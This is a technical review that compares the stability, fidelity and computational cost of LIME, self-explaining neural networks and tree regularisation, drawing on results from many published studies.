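LIME scores best on both similarity measures, though on one by only 0.003. The paper's tables are inconsistent about which measure is cosine and which is Euclidean. LIME's Lipschitz ratio is more than ten times as high as either rival's, so ranking the three methods by this ratio would put LIME last, even though its explanations were closest to the truth on two of the three accuracy measures.

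Even a perfectly accurate explainer would have a positive ratio, because the true contribution $w_m x_m$ changes whenever $x_m$ does. To tell whether 2.17 is too high or 0.17 too low, one would need the ratio for the true contributions. Rahnama and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure robustness and accuracy separately.

LIME's lead in accuracy also depends on how the features are scaled. When Rahnama and colleagues rescaled each feature to run from 0 to 1 instead of standardising it, LIME's rank correlation for logistic regression fell from 0.50 to 0.15, while SHAP's stayed at 0.40. The models predicted about as well as before. The drop is probably partly because $w_m x_m$ depends on where the scale puts zero. Standardising puts zero at the feature's average and the other scaling puts it at the minimum, but LIME compares the input's bin with the other bins in both cases. The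 scaling mattered much less for naive Bayes.

### Why the explanation changes from run to run

LIME draws new random copies of the input on every run, and *Green LIME* (2025) names the resulting instability as the most frequent criticism of the method. Fixing the random seed makes the output repeatable, but it only selects one of the possible answers. In regression theory, the variance of a coefficient between runs is roughly

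$$\text{Var}(\hat{\beta}_j) \approx \frac{s^2}{n_{\text{eff}}\, v_j}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i \pi_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i \pi_i^2}$$

Here $s^2$ is the variance of the surrogate's error, $v_j$ is the variance of feature $j$ among the samples, and $\pi_i$ is the weight of sample $i$. The effective number of samples, $n_{\text{eff}}$, equals the actual number of samples if all the weights are equal, and approaches 1 if a single sample has nearly all the weight.

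A narrow kernel makes $n_{\text{eff}}$ very small. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) analyses LIME for images, where a copy with $k$ missing patches has a weight of $e^{-k/\sigma^2}$ and $\sigma$ is 0.25 by default. A copy missing one patch therefore has a weight of about $10^{-7}$. In an image with 20 patches, a typical copy is missing ten and has a weight of about $10^{-70}$. A random copy has about a 2 in 100,000 chance of keeping at least 19 patches, so a batch of 2,000 copies has only a 4% chance of containing such a copy.

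LIME's code also adds a ridge penalty, which pulls coefficients towards zero. With weights this small, the penalty outweighs the fidelity loss, so the coefficients end up near zero and their order is largely random. Tan and colleagues ran LIME ten times on each of 100 photographs and compared the 20 highest-ranked patches. Even with more than 2,000 samples, the Jaccard similarity between runs was only about 0.4. At narrow widths, removing the weighting made LIME more stable, but removing the ridge penalty helped only slightly.

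A wider kernel leaves more effective samples but makes the explanation less local. *Regional Explanations* (2026) notes that the width is especially hard to choose when there are many features. LIME's default width for tabular data is weakly local, so at least 80% of the 5,000 samples remain effective.

This may be why *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* reports repeatability close to 1 for ordinary LIME on tabular benchmarks. On one of them, a dataset of Californian house prices, LIME gave almost the same explanation each time even though its fidelity was only 0.297. Its surrogate accounted for less than a third of the variance in the predictor's outputs. With thousands of effective samples, even a badly fitting surrogate barely changes between runs.

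The model being explained also affects how repeatable LIME's explanations are. Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026), in *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*, tested LIME on 22 datasets of event sequences, such as the steps in a loan application. A neural network and XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, predicted each sequence's outcome. For ten correctly predicted sequences per dataset, they ran LIME with ten random seeds. In each run, they added events in LIME's order of importance until those events were enough to determine the prediction. They then measured how similar the resulting sets were across runs, with a score of 1 meaning identical sets.

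LIME averaged 0.67 on the neural networks and 0.87 on XGBoost. Three datasets show the range:

| | Traffic fines | Loan applications (2012, accepted) | Hospital treatment (2011, second label) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean events per sequence | 8 | 43 | 152 |
| Repeatability, neural network | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Repeatability, XGBoost | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Seconds per explanation, neural network | 0.06 | 2.15 | 28.71 |
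| Seconds per explanation, XGBoost | 0.04 | 2.98 | 40.55 |

On the hospital data, LIME received the same kind of input with both predictors, so the gap between 0.28 and 0.85 must come largely from the predictors themselves. Longer sequences clearly reduced repeatability for the neural networks (a rank correlation of −0.66) but only slightly for XGBoost (−0.16). The comparison with other explainers also depended on the predictor. Yaacov and colleagues' own causal method was more repeatable than LIME on 17 of the 22 datasets with the neural network, but on only 11 with XGBoost.

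Other studies found similar results. In *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026), LIME scored 0.75 on a stability index with a random forest and 0.52 with LightGBM, another tree ensemble, on a dataset about employees leaving their jobs. LIME scored below SHAP throughout. *Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics* (Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) also found SHAP significantly more stable than LIME over ten explanations of each case.

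### Why the explanation changes between neighbouring inputs

The second complaint about LIME's stability goes back to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, who applied LIME and SHAP to two classifiers on a synthetic dataset with two features. The explanations were stable for a linear support vector machine, which separates the classes with a straight line, but for a two-layer neural network they varied considerably between some neighbouring points. LIME and SHAP also often disagreed with each other.

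Some of this variation is correct, because a curved predictor has different slopes at different points. The variance formula above shows that sampling noise also contributes. A linear surrogate fits a linear predictor exactly, so $s^2$ is zero and every random draw gives the same coefficients, but fitting a curved predictor leaves some error and therefore some noise. Comparing the two classifiers cannot show how much of the variation came from real changes in slope and how much from sampling.

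In another of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's experiments, adding slight noise to an image of a handwritten digit barely changed the predicted probability but changed the explanations considerably, sometimes dramatically. All the methods they tested were sensitive to small perturbations, LIME most notably. They also found two almost identical photographs with predicted probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307 but very different explanations. The explainer in that case used the network's gradients and no random sampling, so better sampling alone can't guarantee stable explanations.

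This gives training-time methods a potential advantage. Taking more samples reduces only the noise, whereas training a predictor to be more nearly linear around each input should reduce $s^2$, which improves both fidelity and repeatability. It should also make the slopes change less from one input to the next.

### Repairs that leave the predictor alone

Many variants of LIME are meant to improve it without retraining anything. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) sorts them by the step they change, such as how they draw samples or what kind of surrogate they fit.

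GLIME, the repair that Tan and colleagues propose, changes the sampling. One version, GLIME-Binomial, draws copies near the input more often and gives every copy the same weight. It keeps each patch with probability

$$P(\text{keep}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2}}$$

With unlimited samples, it gives the same explanation as LIME. Tan and colleagues prove that the following numbers of samples are enough to get within $\epsilon$ of that explanation with probability $1-\delta$, up to a constant factor:

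$$n_{\text{LIME}} \sim \frac{d^9\, 2^{8d}\, e^{8/\sigma^2}}{\epsilon^2} \log\frac{4d}{\delta}, \qquad n_{\text{GLIME}} \sim \frac{d^5\, e^{4/\sigma^2}}{\epsilon^2} \log\frac{4d}{\delta}$$

Tan and colleagues infer that LIME needs exponentially more samples as the number of patches $d$ grows, but they base this on sample counts that are sufficient and may not be necessary. LIME might need far fewer, so the experiments are better evidence.

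In those experiments, GLIME-Binomial gave stable explanations with only 200 to 400 samples at the default width of 0.25. This result is less impressive than it looks, because at that width the formula keeps each patch with probability 0.9999999. For an image with 20 patches, fewer than one in a thousand batches of 400 copies would include a copy with a missing patch. A fit to 400 identical images gives every patch the same coefficient on every run, so the explanation is perfectly repeatable but contains no information. GLIME-Gauss, another version, avoids this problem by adding random noise to the image, and it stabilised just as quickly. GLIME-Binomial also needed fewer samples than LIME at wider kernels, where its copies do differ.

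Tan and colleagues also report better local fidelity for GLIME than for LIME. With 2,048 samples, LIME's $R^2$ was close to zero at widths of 0.25 and 0.5, and GLIME's was higher at every width. But LIME's $R^2$ was calculated on its own samples, so the two methods were not compared on the same neighbourhood. Ten people also rated how well the explanations helped them understand the model's wrong predictions, and gave GLIME 3.42 out of 5 and LIME 2.33.

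*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) introduces HF-LIME, which changes both LIME's sampling and its surrogate. HF-LIME draws samples from a ball around the input and fits a surrogate made of straight segments, so debt, for example, could start to matter only above 40% of income. The paper compares it with LIME and with LEMON, an older method that uses the same sampling as HF-LIME but keeps a linear surrogate. The test covered five datasets, three kinds of predictor and six kernel widths, and used 50,000 new samples to score each surrogate.

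On average, LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's and HF-LIME's was 65% lower. Better sampling alone therefore brought most of the gain, without making the explanation any harder to read. Two settings from a dataset about wine show how much the error depends on the kernel width:

| Predictor and kernel width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, 0.3 | 0.101 | 0.040 | 0.019 |
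| Naive Bayes, 4.0 | 0.848 | 0.282 | 0.226 |

These are root mean squared errors on predicted probabilities, so a surrogate that always predicted 0.5 could not have an error above 0.5. LIME's error exceeded that at the wide setting, where the test samples probably lay far outside the region LIME had sampled. Such cases inflate the average gain, but the result at the narrow setting does not depend on them.

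*ABLE* approximates the predictor's decision boundary. For each of many points near the input, it finds a small change that flips the decision, then another that flips it back. It then fits a logistic regression to the resulting pairs of points, which lie on either side of the boundary. Compared with LIME, GLIME and two other variants on 18 combinations of dataset and neural network, ABLE had the best fidelity in 16 and ranked best for stability in 12, with ties in four cases. But ABLE was tested in four versions, which gave it more chances to come first, and the fidelity of each other method was measured on that method's own neighbourhood. When the input is far from the boundary, ABLE also explains something different from LIME, because it describes what separates the two decisions rather than how the output behaves around the input.

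*ITL-LIME* (2025) uses real records from a related dataset when data are scarce, and it had higher local fidelity than LIME and five variants on 40 test inputs per dataset. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, replacing the linear surrogate with a neural decision tree raised fidelity on the Californian house prices from 0.297 to 0.960, but the explanations varied slightly more between runs.

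Given these gains, comparing a training-time method with plain LIME alone can't show whether it is preferable to better sampling. If retraining a predictor halves LIME's error, retraining helps, but better sampling might have reduced the error as much on the original predictor.

### Better fidelity from missing the prediction

LIME's surrogate does not have to match the predictor at the explained input. In the lending example, it gave the applicant 0.61 where the predictor gave 0.60. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) measured how much LIME gains from this freedom by comparing it with an exact method. That method finds the most faithful linear surrogate that matches the predictor at $x$ and has at most five non-zero coefficients. The test used neural networks on 16 datasets, with ten inputs from each, for 160 tasks. Every method received the same 5,000 samples.

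Koriche and colleagues scaled the outputs to run from −1 to 1 and used two measures of error:

$$F(w) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\tfrac{1}{4}\bigl(w \cdot z - f(z)\bigr)^2\Bigr], \qquad R(w) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\tfrac{1}{4}\bigl(f(z) - f(x)\bigr)^2 \,\Big|\, w \cdot z = w \cdot x\Bigr]$$

The fidelity error $F$ is the usual average over a neighbourhood. The relevance error $R$ covers only the neighbours to which the surrogate gives the same output as it gives $x$. Unless coefficients cancel, these are the neighbours that share the values of the features named in the explanation. For a yes-or-no decision, $R$ is the share of these neighbours that get a different decision from the model than $x$ does.

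LIME often had a lower fidelity error than the exact method, for example 0.094 against 0.104 on the COMPAS data. But in all 160 tasks, its surrogate did not match the predictor's output at the explained input. The average gap ranged from 0.026 to 0.783 between datasets, and in 7 of the 80 classification tasks the gap exceeded 1, enough to put the surrogate on the wrong side of the decision. LIME's advantage in fidelity error grew with the gap, with a correlation of 0.92. When an exact method has found its optimum, only a surrogate that breaks one of its conditions can have a lower error. LIME kept to five features, so the condition it broke was matching the predictor at the explained input. Even without meeting that condition, LIME had the higher fidelity error in 56 tasks.

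The ranking reversed on relevance, where LIME's error was higher than the exact method's on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the other, with a median ratio of 1.3. On a credit-approval dataset, 4.3% of the neighbours who shared the features in LIME's explanation got a different decision, compared with 0.7% for the exact method. More data did not help LIME, which did worse with 100,000 samples than the exact method did with 100 on all four datasets where Koriche and colleagues varied the sample size.

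Koriche and colleagues designed their methods for relevance, so it is not a neutral measure. The formula for $R$ also does not directly penalise the gap at $x$, so requiring a match there must have helped by changing which features the surrogate used. Still, an applicant who reads "refused because of debt and missed payments" would probably assume that similar people with the same debt and missed payments were refused too, and LIME's better fidelity score did not make that assumption safer.

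### How the time grows

LIME's time per explanation has two main parts:

$$t \approx m\,c_f + c_g(m, d)$$

Here $m$ is the number of samples, $c_f$ is the time for one predictor query, and $c_g$ is the time to fit the surrogate, which grows with both $m$ and the number of features $d$. With 5,000 samples, the queries take five seconds at one millisecond each and more than four minutes at 50 milliseconds each. Running them in batches can shorten this considerably. Halving the typical noise in a coefficient takes four times as many queries, because the coefficient's variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples.

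Making LIME stable by adding samples alone takes a lot of computation. Tan and colleagues note that an earlier fix, which uses a statistical test to decide how many samples are needed, greatly increases computation time. *Green LIME* instead chooses samples using the design of experiments, a branch of statistics for choosing informative measurements.

LIME takes longer on larger inputs. In Yaacov and colleagues' tests on a laptop-class processor, it took between 0.04 and 40.55 seconds per explanation, and longer sequences slowed it down most. It finished on all 22 datasets, whereas Kernel SHAP ran out of memory on 12. The team's own causal method took up to 681 seconds.

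Koriche and colleagues timed explainers on inputs with 12 to 1,652 yes-or-no features. Their exact method took 0.088 seconds with 17 features, became slower than LIME at around 40, and usually hit its 120-second limit with 149 or more. LIME was consistently faster than MAPLE, another local linear explainer, which took 57.7 seconds with 1,652 features. A fast approximation of the exact method never took more than 0.141 seconds and was almost as faithful, though it ran on a graphics processor, unlike the exact method.

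Whether faster explanations make up for extra training time therefore depends largely on how long LIME takes on the task. Suppose a training-time method needs 60 more seconds of training and then explains predictions almost instantly. It makes up that time after 1,000 explanations if LIME takes 0.06 seconds for each, as on the traffic fines, but after only two if LIME takes 40.55 seconds, as on the hospital data.

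## Self-explaining neural networks: building stable explanations into the architecture

A predictor that computes its own linear coefficients needs no surrogate, so it avoids LIME's random samples and repeated fitting. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, proposed a network of this kind. They started from a linear model and let its coefficients depend on the input:

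$$f(x) = \theta(x)\cdot h(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i(x)\,h_i(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is a short list of concepts. For a table with meaningful columns, the concepts are the features themselves, so $h(x) = x$. For images, a neural network learns the concepts. Another network, $\theta$, produces a coefficient for each concept, and the explanation consists of the concepts and their coefficients.

The explanation needs no extra fitting because the network must compute $\theta(x)$ to make its prediction. One run of the network gives both the prediction and the explanation, whereas LIME needs thousands of runs to explain one prediction.

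Point fidelity is also perfect, since the coefficients add up to the prediction by construction. But this means little without further constraints. The refused applicant from the lending example has debts of 50% of income (5 in units of ten points), three missed payments and a score of 0.60. Many pairs of coefficients give exactly that score:

| Coefficient for debt | Coefficient for missed payments | Prediction | Gap from the true slopes |
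|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

The first pair attributes the prediction only to debt, and the second only to missed payments. A flexible network could use either pair, or switch between them from one applicant to the next, without changing any prediction. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that the unconstrained network is no more interpretable than any other deep network.

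### The penalty

The penalty pushes $\theta(x)$ towards the usual meaning of linear coefficients, the rates at which the prediction changes with each feature. Writing $z = h(x)$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x f = \nabla_z f \; J_h(x)$$

where the Jacobian $J_h$ contains the rate at which each concept changes with each input. If the coefficients were constant, $\nabla_z f$ would equal $\theta$. Substituting $\theta(x)$ for it gives a condition that training can check, and the penalty is the size of the violation:

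$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \bigl\lVert \nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^\top J_h(x) \bigr\rVert$$

The first term measures how the prediction responds to a small change in the input, and the second measures how it would respond if the coefficients stayed fixed. By the product rule, their difference is $h(x)^\top J_\theta(x)$, the rate at which the coefficients change with the input, weighted by the concepts' values.

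The last column of the table shows the penalty if the predictor's true slopes are 0.12 for debt and 0.04 for missed payments. Using those slopes as the coefficients would remove the gap but change the prediction from 0.60 to 0.72. Without a constant term, no pair of coefficients matches both the slopes and the prediction, so training can bring the penalty to zero only by changing the predictor.

The full training loss is

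$$\mathcal{L}_y + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_\theta + \xi\,\mathcal{L}_h$$

$\mathcal{L}_y$ is the prediction error, and $\lambda$ is the regularisation weight. $\mathcal{L}_h$ applies only when the network learns its concepts. It penalises a decoder's error in reconstructing the input from those concepts, and a sparsity term keeps few of them active at once.

A low penalty does not guarantee stable coefficients, because changes in different coefficients can cancel out in the penalty. For the function $f = \sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}$ with coefficients $\theta_i = x_i/f$, the penalty is zero everywhere except at the origin. Yet the coefficients change from 0.6 and 0.8 at (3, 4) to 0.8 and 0.6 at (4, 3).

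The penalty also slows training, since it contains a gradient that each training step has to differentiate again. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give no training times, so we can't calculate from their results how many explanations it would take for the time saved over post-hoc methods to offset the slower training.

### The comparison with LIME and SHAP

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested the design on standard tabular datasets, the COMPAS data and the MNIST handwritten digits. On MNIST, the network classified 99.11% of test images correctly with no penalty and 98.7% with the strongest one ($\lambda = 1$). The unpenalised figure is slightly above what a standard network of similar design typically achieves, so explainability reduced accuracy very little there, though MNIST is an easy dataset. On COMPAS, the network's accuracy was 82.02%, against 78.54% for logistic regression. It therefore outperformed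 an interpretable model, but only a comparison with an ordinary neural network trained on the same data could show whether the self-explaining design reduced accuracy.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested faithfulness by removing features, recording how much the probability of the predicted class dropped, and correlating the drops with the relevance scores. They report an advantage over LIME and SHAP but show the correlations only in a plot. With a self-explaining network, one can remove a feature by setting its coefficient to zero, which they consider more reliable than altering the input. The drop in the network's output is then exactly $\theta_i(x)h_i(x)$, so agreement with the coefficients is partly built in. Setting one coefficient to zero also leaves the others unchanged, even if the network used the removed feature to compute them. If missed payments affected the score only by changing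 the coefficient for debt, their own coefficient would be zero and removing them this way would change nothing, so the explanation would pass the test despite omitting a feature that mattered.

For stability, they used the worst-case Lipschitz ratio, and the self-explaining network had a consistently and substantially lower ratio than every other method. Several choices affected this result:

- **Samples.** LIME and SHAP drew 100 samples per explanation. For LIME on tabular data this is a fiftieth of the default, which makes the typical sampling noise about seven times larger. That counts against LIME, especially since a search for the worst case tends to pick out the noisiest explanations.
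- **Search.** The search for LIME's worst case could try only 40 inputs, compared with 200 for the other post-hoc methods. For the self-explaining network, the search followed the gradient, which is usually much more effective, so this choice favours LIME.
- **Type of explanation.** SHAP reports contributions, which vary with the feature values, while the self-explaining network reports slopes. SHAP would therefore get a worse ratio even if both explained the same linear model perfectly.
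- **Distance.** With learned concepts, the ratio for the self-explaining network divides by the change in the concepts. For methods that explain raw inputs, it divides by the change in the input, so the two are on different scales.

LIME and SHAP also explained a separate black-box model rather than the self-explaining network, so the gap combines the effect of the training with that of the explainer. Running LIME on the self-explaining network would have helped to separate the two effects.

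Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola provide some evidence that the training matters. Within their design, a stronger penalty made the coefficients more stable on COMPAS and on a breast-cancer dataset. The stronger penalty often improved accuracy too, although there was a trade-off overall. For two people in the COMPAS data who differed only in race, the penalised network gave more consistent explanations than the unpenalised one.

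Changing only the explainer can also make a large difference to stability. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) applied three methods to the same neural network, trained on census data. On a robustness scale where scores below 50 indicate high instability, LIME averaged 17.77 and SHAP 13.50. DeepLIFT, which works backwards through the network's activations instead of fitting a surrogate, averaged 85.03. Much of the stability that a self-explaining network gains over LIME could therefore come from avoiding LIME rather than from the architecture.

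### Later tests on readable features

The design has held up best on tables, where the concepts are simply the input features. Alabdallah, Hamed and colleagues (2024), in *CoxSE*, adapted it to survival analysis, which predicts the time until an event such as a patient's death. They compared it with a linear Cox model, the standard white box in that field, and with DeepSurv, a black-box network that they explained with SHAP. The figures below are the percentage of comparable pairs of patients that each model ranked correctly:

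| Dataset | Linear Cox model | DeepSurv | Self-explaining network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood-test study (7,874 people) | 78.33 | 78.45 | 78.57 |
| US cancer registry (458,117 people) | 80.05 | 84.35 | 84.37 |

The self-explaining network matched the black box on both datasets. Only the cancer registry gave much reason to prefer either to the white box.

The self-explaining network's explanations were also more stable than SHAP's explanations of DeepSurv. Alabdallah and colleagues measured the angle between explanations, so the scale of the outputs could not affect the result, but they were still comparing the network's slopes with SHAP's contributions. The linear model was the most stable because its coefficients are the same for everyone, and a very strong penalty turns the self-explaining network into a linear model too.

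The penalty may not explain much of the gain in stability. The tuned penalty weight was 0.5 on synthetic data where the true relationship was linear, but only between 0.000003 and 0.00004 on the other four datasets. Weights that small probably had little effect on training.

In a fairer comparison, Alabdallah and colleagues used SHAP to explain the self-explaining network itself. They converted the network's slopes into contributions and compared the resulting feature ranking with SHAP's. The two rankings agreed much more closely than they did for a neural additive model, which sums a separate function of each feature. This is better evidence of faithfulness than the original removal test, because SHAP changes the inputs and so also captures a feature's effect on the other coefficients.

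In *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation*, Nowosadko, Ruggeri and Terra (2025) used the design to choose which base stations a phone connects to. In a simulation with three phones and three stations, it earned a mean reward of 1.805, against 1.803 for an ordinary network and 1.428 for the best existing rule of thumb. Its median reward was slightly lower than the ordinary network's (1.807 against 1.890). A stronger penalty reduced the reward. Summaries of its explanations correlated strongly with those of DeepLIFT and another gradient-based method, but at best weakly with those of a gradient-based version of SHAP.

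### Whether the learned concepts mean anything

The results are much worse when the network has to learn its concepts. *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash, 2019) points out that the penalty constrains the coefficients $\theta$ but not the concepts $h$. Zheng and colleagues trained a self-explaining network with 12 concepts on MNIST, then searched for small changes to an image that would alter its concepts but not the predicted digit. In one case, the network still classified an altered 9 as a 9, and the coefficients barely changed, but the concepts were close to those of a 2. Across the test set, altered images were often closer in their concepts to an image of another digit than unaltered images were to others of the same digit.

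The stability measure does not detect this failure. It divides by the change in the concepts, so an attack that changes them drastically makes the ratio smaller. Zheng and colleagues also attacked a related network that compares each image with 15 learned prototypes and has fixed coefficients. Because the coefficients are fixed, the ratio is zero for every input, a perfect score. Yet after a small change to an image of a 2, the closest prototype was a 0, although the network still predicted 2. These are worst cases found by deliberate search, as are those in the original comparison with LIME.

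Even without an attack, the concepts can be hard to understand. Four graduate students rebuilt the design from scratch, partly because the public code appeared to have a major bug, and described the results in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. The accompanying code page lists accuracies of 98.9% on MNIST and 80.9% on COMPAS, close to the original figures. But the penalty reduced accuracy considerably more than Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had reported, and the explanations rarely made sense.

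The students blame part of the problem on how the design presents concepts. It illustrates each concept with the images that activate it most, but the images that activate it least would be just as legitimate and could suggest a different meaning. A single concept can also combine several properties, such as the thickness and roundness of a digit. The students tried another kind of autoencoder, which encourages each concept to capture one property, but the concepts still overlapped. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, an account of another reimplementation, adds that an autoencoder's concepts may contain information irrelevant to the prediction, because the autoencoder has to reconstruct the whole image.

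Sawada (2022) later used contrastive learning, which trains a network by comparing examples, to make the concepts more readable in *C-SENN*. Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) judged that the early versions lacked accuracy and general applicability. Their network, *Q-SENN*, uses about five features per class on average and marks each as counting for or against the class. They report that it keeps most or all of a black box's accuracy on more complex images.

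### Explanations that hide what the predictor uses

A more serious problem is that a network can base its predictions on features that its explanation omits. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, studied this in self-explaining networks for graphs, which are sets of connected nodes. These networks have a different design, in which one part selects a few nodes as the explanation and another predicts the label from those nodes alone.

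In one task, the label depends on whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, which carry no information about the label. The first part of the model, which selects the explanation, can count the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The second part predicts the label from the selected node's colour. The predictions are then all correct, but the explanations never include the red and blue nodes that determine the label.

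Azzolin and colleagues first deliberately trained networks to do this. On the coloured graphs, some established faithfulness measures rejected almost none of the resulting explanations. Their own test keeps the selected nodes, removes various parts of the rest of the graph and checks whether the prediction changes. It rejected about half, though it can also reject faithful explanations.

The same failure appeared in networks that nobody had manipulated. One design classified 98.9% of the coloured graphs correctly, but the test rejected 86.8% of its explanations. On a graph version of MNIST, the same design often highlighted the background instead of the digit, and the test rejected 99.5% of its explanations. Another design highlighted the digit, and the test rejected only 2.4% of its explanations. Ordinary training can therefore produce either result, and a network's accuracy does not show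 which one it produced.

The network of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola could in principle hide information in the same way, because it computes its coefficients from the whole input. If one concept had the value 1 for every applicant, the network could put the entire prediction into that concept's coefficient and set the others to zero. Their penalty discourages this because it would move the coefficients far from the predictor's true slopes, but only if the penalty is strong enough. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* that several later networks based on this design omit the penalty.

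## Tree regularisation: training a network that a small decision tree can imitate

LIME and self-explaining networks explain one prediction at a time. A small decision tree that reproduced a predictor's decisions for every applicant would also show a lender how the predictor works in general. In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) proposed tree regularisation, a method of training a network so that such a tree exists. Their goal is a model that a person can simulate, meaning that the person can work through every step from input to prediction in a reasonable time.

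Because one tree covers every case, its fidelity is the share of all held-out cases on which it gives the same label as the network, with no neighbourhood to choose. The natural post-hoc comparison is a tree distilled from an ordinary network, rather than LIME. The distilled tree is fitted to the finished network's predictions instead of the true outcomes. This takes only a few lines of code, as *ReasonX* (2026) demonstrates with a tree of depth three.

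### The training loop

Wu and colleagues measure a tree's complexity by its average path length, the mean number of tests a case goes through before it reaches a decision. Suppose this tree imitates the lender's predictor for 100 applicants:

| Applicants | Decision | Tests | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than two missed payments | Accept | 1 | 60 |
| Two or more missed, debts above 45% of income | Refuse | 2 | 25 |
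| Two or three missed, debts of 45% or less | Accept | 3 | 10 |
| Four or more missed, debts of 45% or less | Refuse | 3 | 5 |

$$\text{Average path length} = \frac{60 \times 1 + 25 \times 2 + 15 \times 3}{100} = 1.55$$

If 60 applicants needed all three tests and only 15 needed one, the average would be 2.45, although the tree would still contain three tests. Average path length therefore reflects the work in a typical case better than tree size does.

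The training loss adds this length to the prediction error:

$$\min_W \; \sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell\bigl(y_n, f(x_n; W)\bigr) + \lambda\,\Omega(W), \qquad \Omega(W) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{PathLength}(\text{tree}_W, x_n)$$

$W$ is the set of network weights, $\text{tree}_W$ is the tree fitted to that network's labels, and $\lambda$ is the regularisation weight. Gradient descent can't minimise $\Omega$ directly. Most tiny changes to the weights leave every label unchanged, and so leave the tree unchanged, while a few flip a label and make the path length jump. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, much smaller network, $\hat\Omega$, to estimate the path length from the weights. Its output is differentiable, so it can replace $\Omega$ in the loss. The loop has five steps:

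1. Update the predictor's weights on a batch of training data.
2. Fit a tree to the predictor's yes-or-no outputs and prune the branches that do not help on validation data.
3. Calculate the tree's average path length and store it with the weights that produced it.
4. At intervals, retrain the estimator $\hat\Omega$ on the stored pairs by minimising its squared error.
5. Add $\lambda\hat\Omega(W)$ to the loss in the next updates.

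The predictor can have tens of thousands of weights, but the loop yields few examples to learn from. Wu and colleagues therefore add examples from randomly chosen weights and from unpenalised networks. They discard old examples because the predictor has since changed.

### Accuracy at a given tree size

A synthetic test used 100 sequences, each with 50 steps and 14 yes-or-no features, seven of which were noise. The correct label depended on one feature and a hidden state. With a strong penalty, the tree shrank to three tests that matched the true rule. The penalised network reached an AUC of about 0.9 with an average path length near 10. Networks with L1 or L2 penalties, which shrink the weights, needed a path length above 25.

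Wu and colleagues then tested the tree penalty on records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis and 53,236 people with HIV, and on speech recordings from 630 people. For small trees, the penalty generally gave an AUC 0.03 to 0.15 higher than L1 or L2 at the same path length. It also outperformed trees trained directly on the data.

The appendix to *Beyond Sparsity* contains some further baselines. The sepsis path lengths below are totals over five outcomes, and the AUC is for predicting mechanical ventilation:

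| Model | Speech: path length | Speech: AUC | Sepsis: path length | Sepsis: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large network, no penalty | 69.0 | 0.962 | 94.2 | 0.878 |
| Large network, medium tree penalty | 28.4 | 0.900 | 48.2 | 0.834 |
| Large network, strong tree penalty | 17.2 | 0.708 | 26.1 | 0.675 |
| Five-unit network, no penalty | 49.3 | 0.945 | 45.4 | 0.880 |
| Logistic regression | 23.5 | 0.775 | 32.5 | 0.824 |
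| Tree trained alone | 59.2 | 0.867 | 76.2 | 0.851 |

On the sepsis data, a five-unit network had a shorter path length and a higher AUC on all five outcomes than the larger network trained with the medium penalty. Logistic regression, which is already a white box, came close to the penalised network's AUC with a much shorter path length. The penalty did better on speech, where no small network came near a path length of 28, and on HIV mortality. For HIV mortality, a strongly penalised network had an AUC of 0.758 at a total path length of 23.9, compared with 0.703 at 38.9 for logistic regression and 0.681 at 58.3 for a five-unit network.

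All these comparisons report the network's AUC and the tree's path length. Someone who works through the tree by hand gets the tree's prediction, which may be less accurate than the network's. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found that surrogates with high fidelity to a regression network sometimes predicted worse than linear models trained directly on the data.

*Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2021) did test the trees' own predictions on one sepsis task. Trees distilled from penalised networks reached a higher AUC at a lower path length than trees trained on the raw data, especially at medium sizes. This is better evidence that the training produces useful trees, but also raises Rudin's question of why anyone would keep the network once the tree predicts almost as well.

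### Agreement between tree and network

In the 2017 experiments, the tree agreed with the penalised network on 81% to 93% of test cases, depending on the outcome. Such agreement means little if most cases get the same label. The sepsis trees in the 2021 paper show how many training cases the network gave each label. It gave the same label to 94% of cases for death within 90 days, and to 98% for the maximum dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A tree that always gave the most common label would match the network on 94% and 98% of those cases, which is higher than the reported fidelities of 0.88 and 0.93. The reported fidelities come from test data and from networks half the size, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but a fidelity of about 0.9 is clearly weak evidence here that the tree imitates the network.

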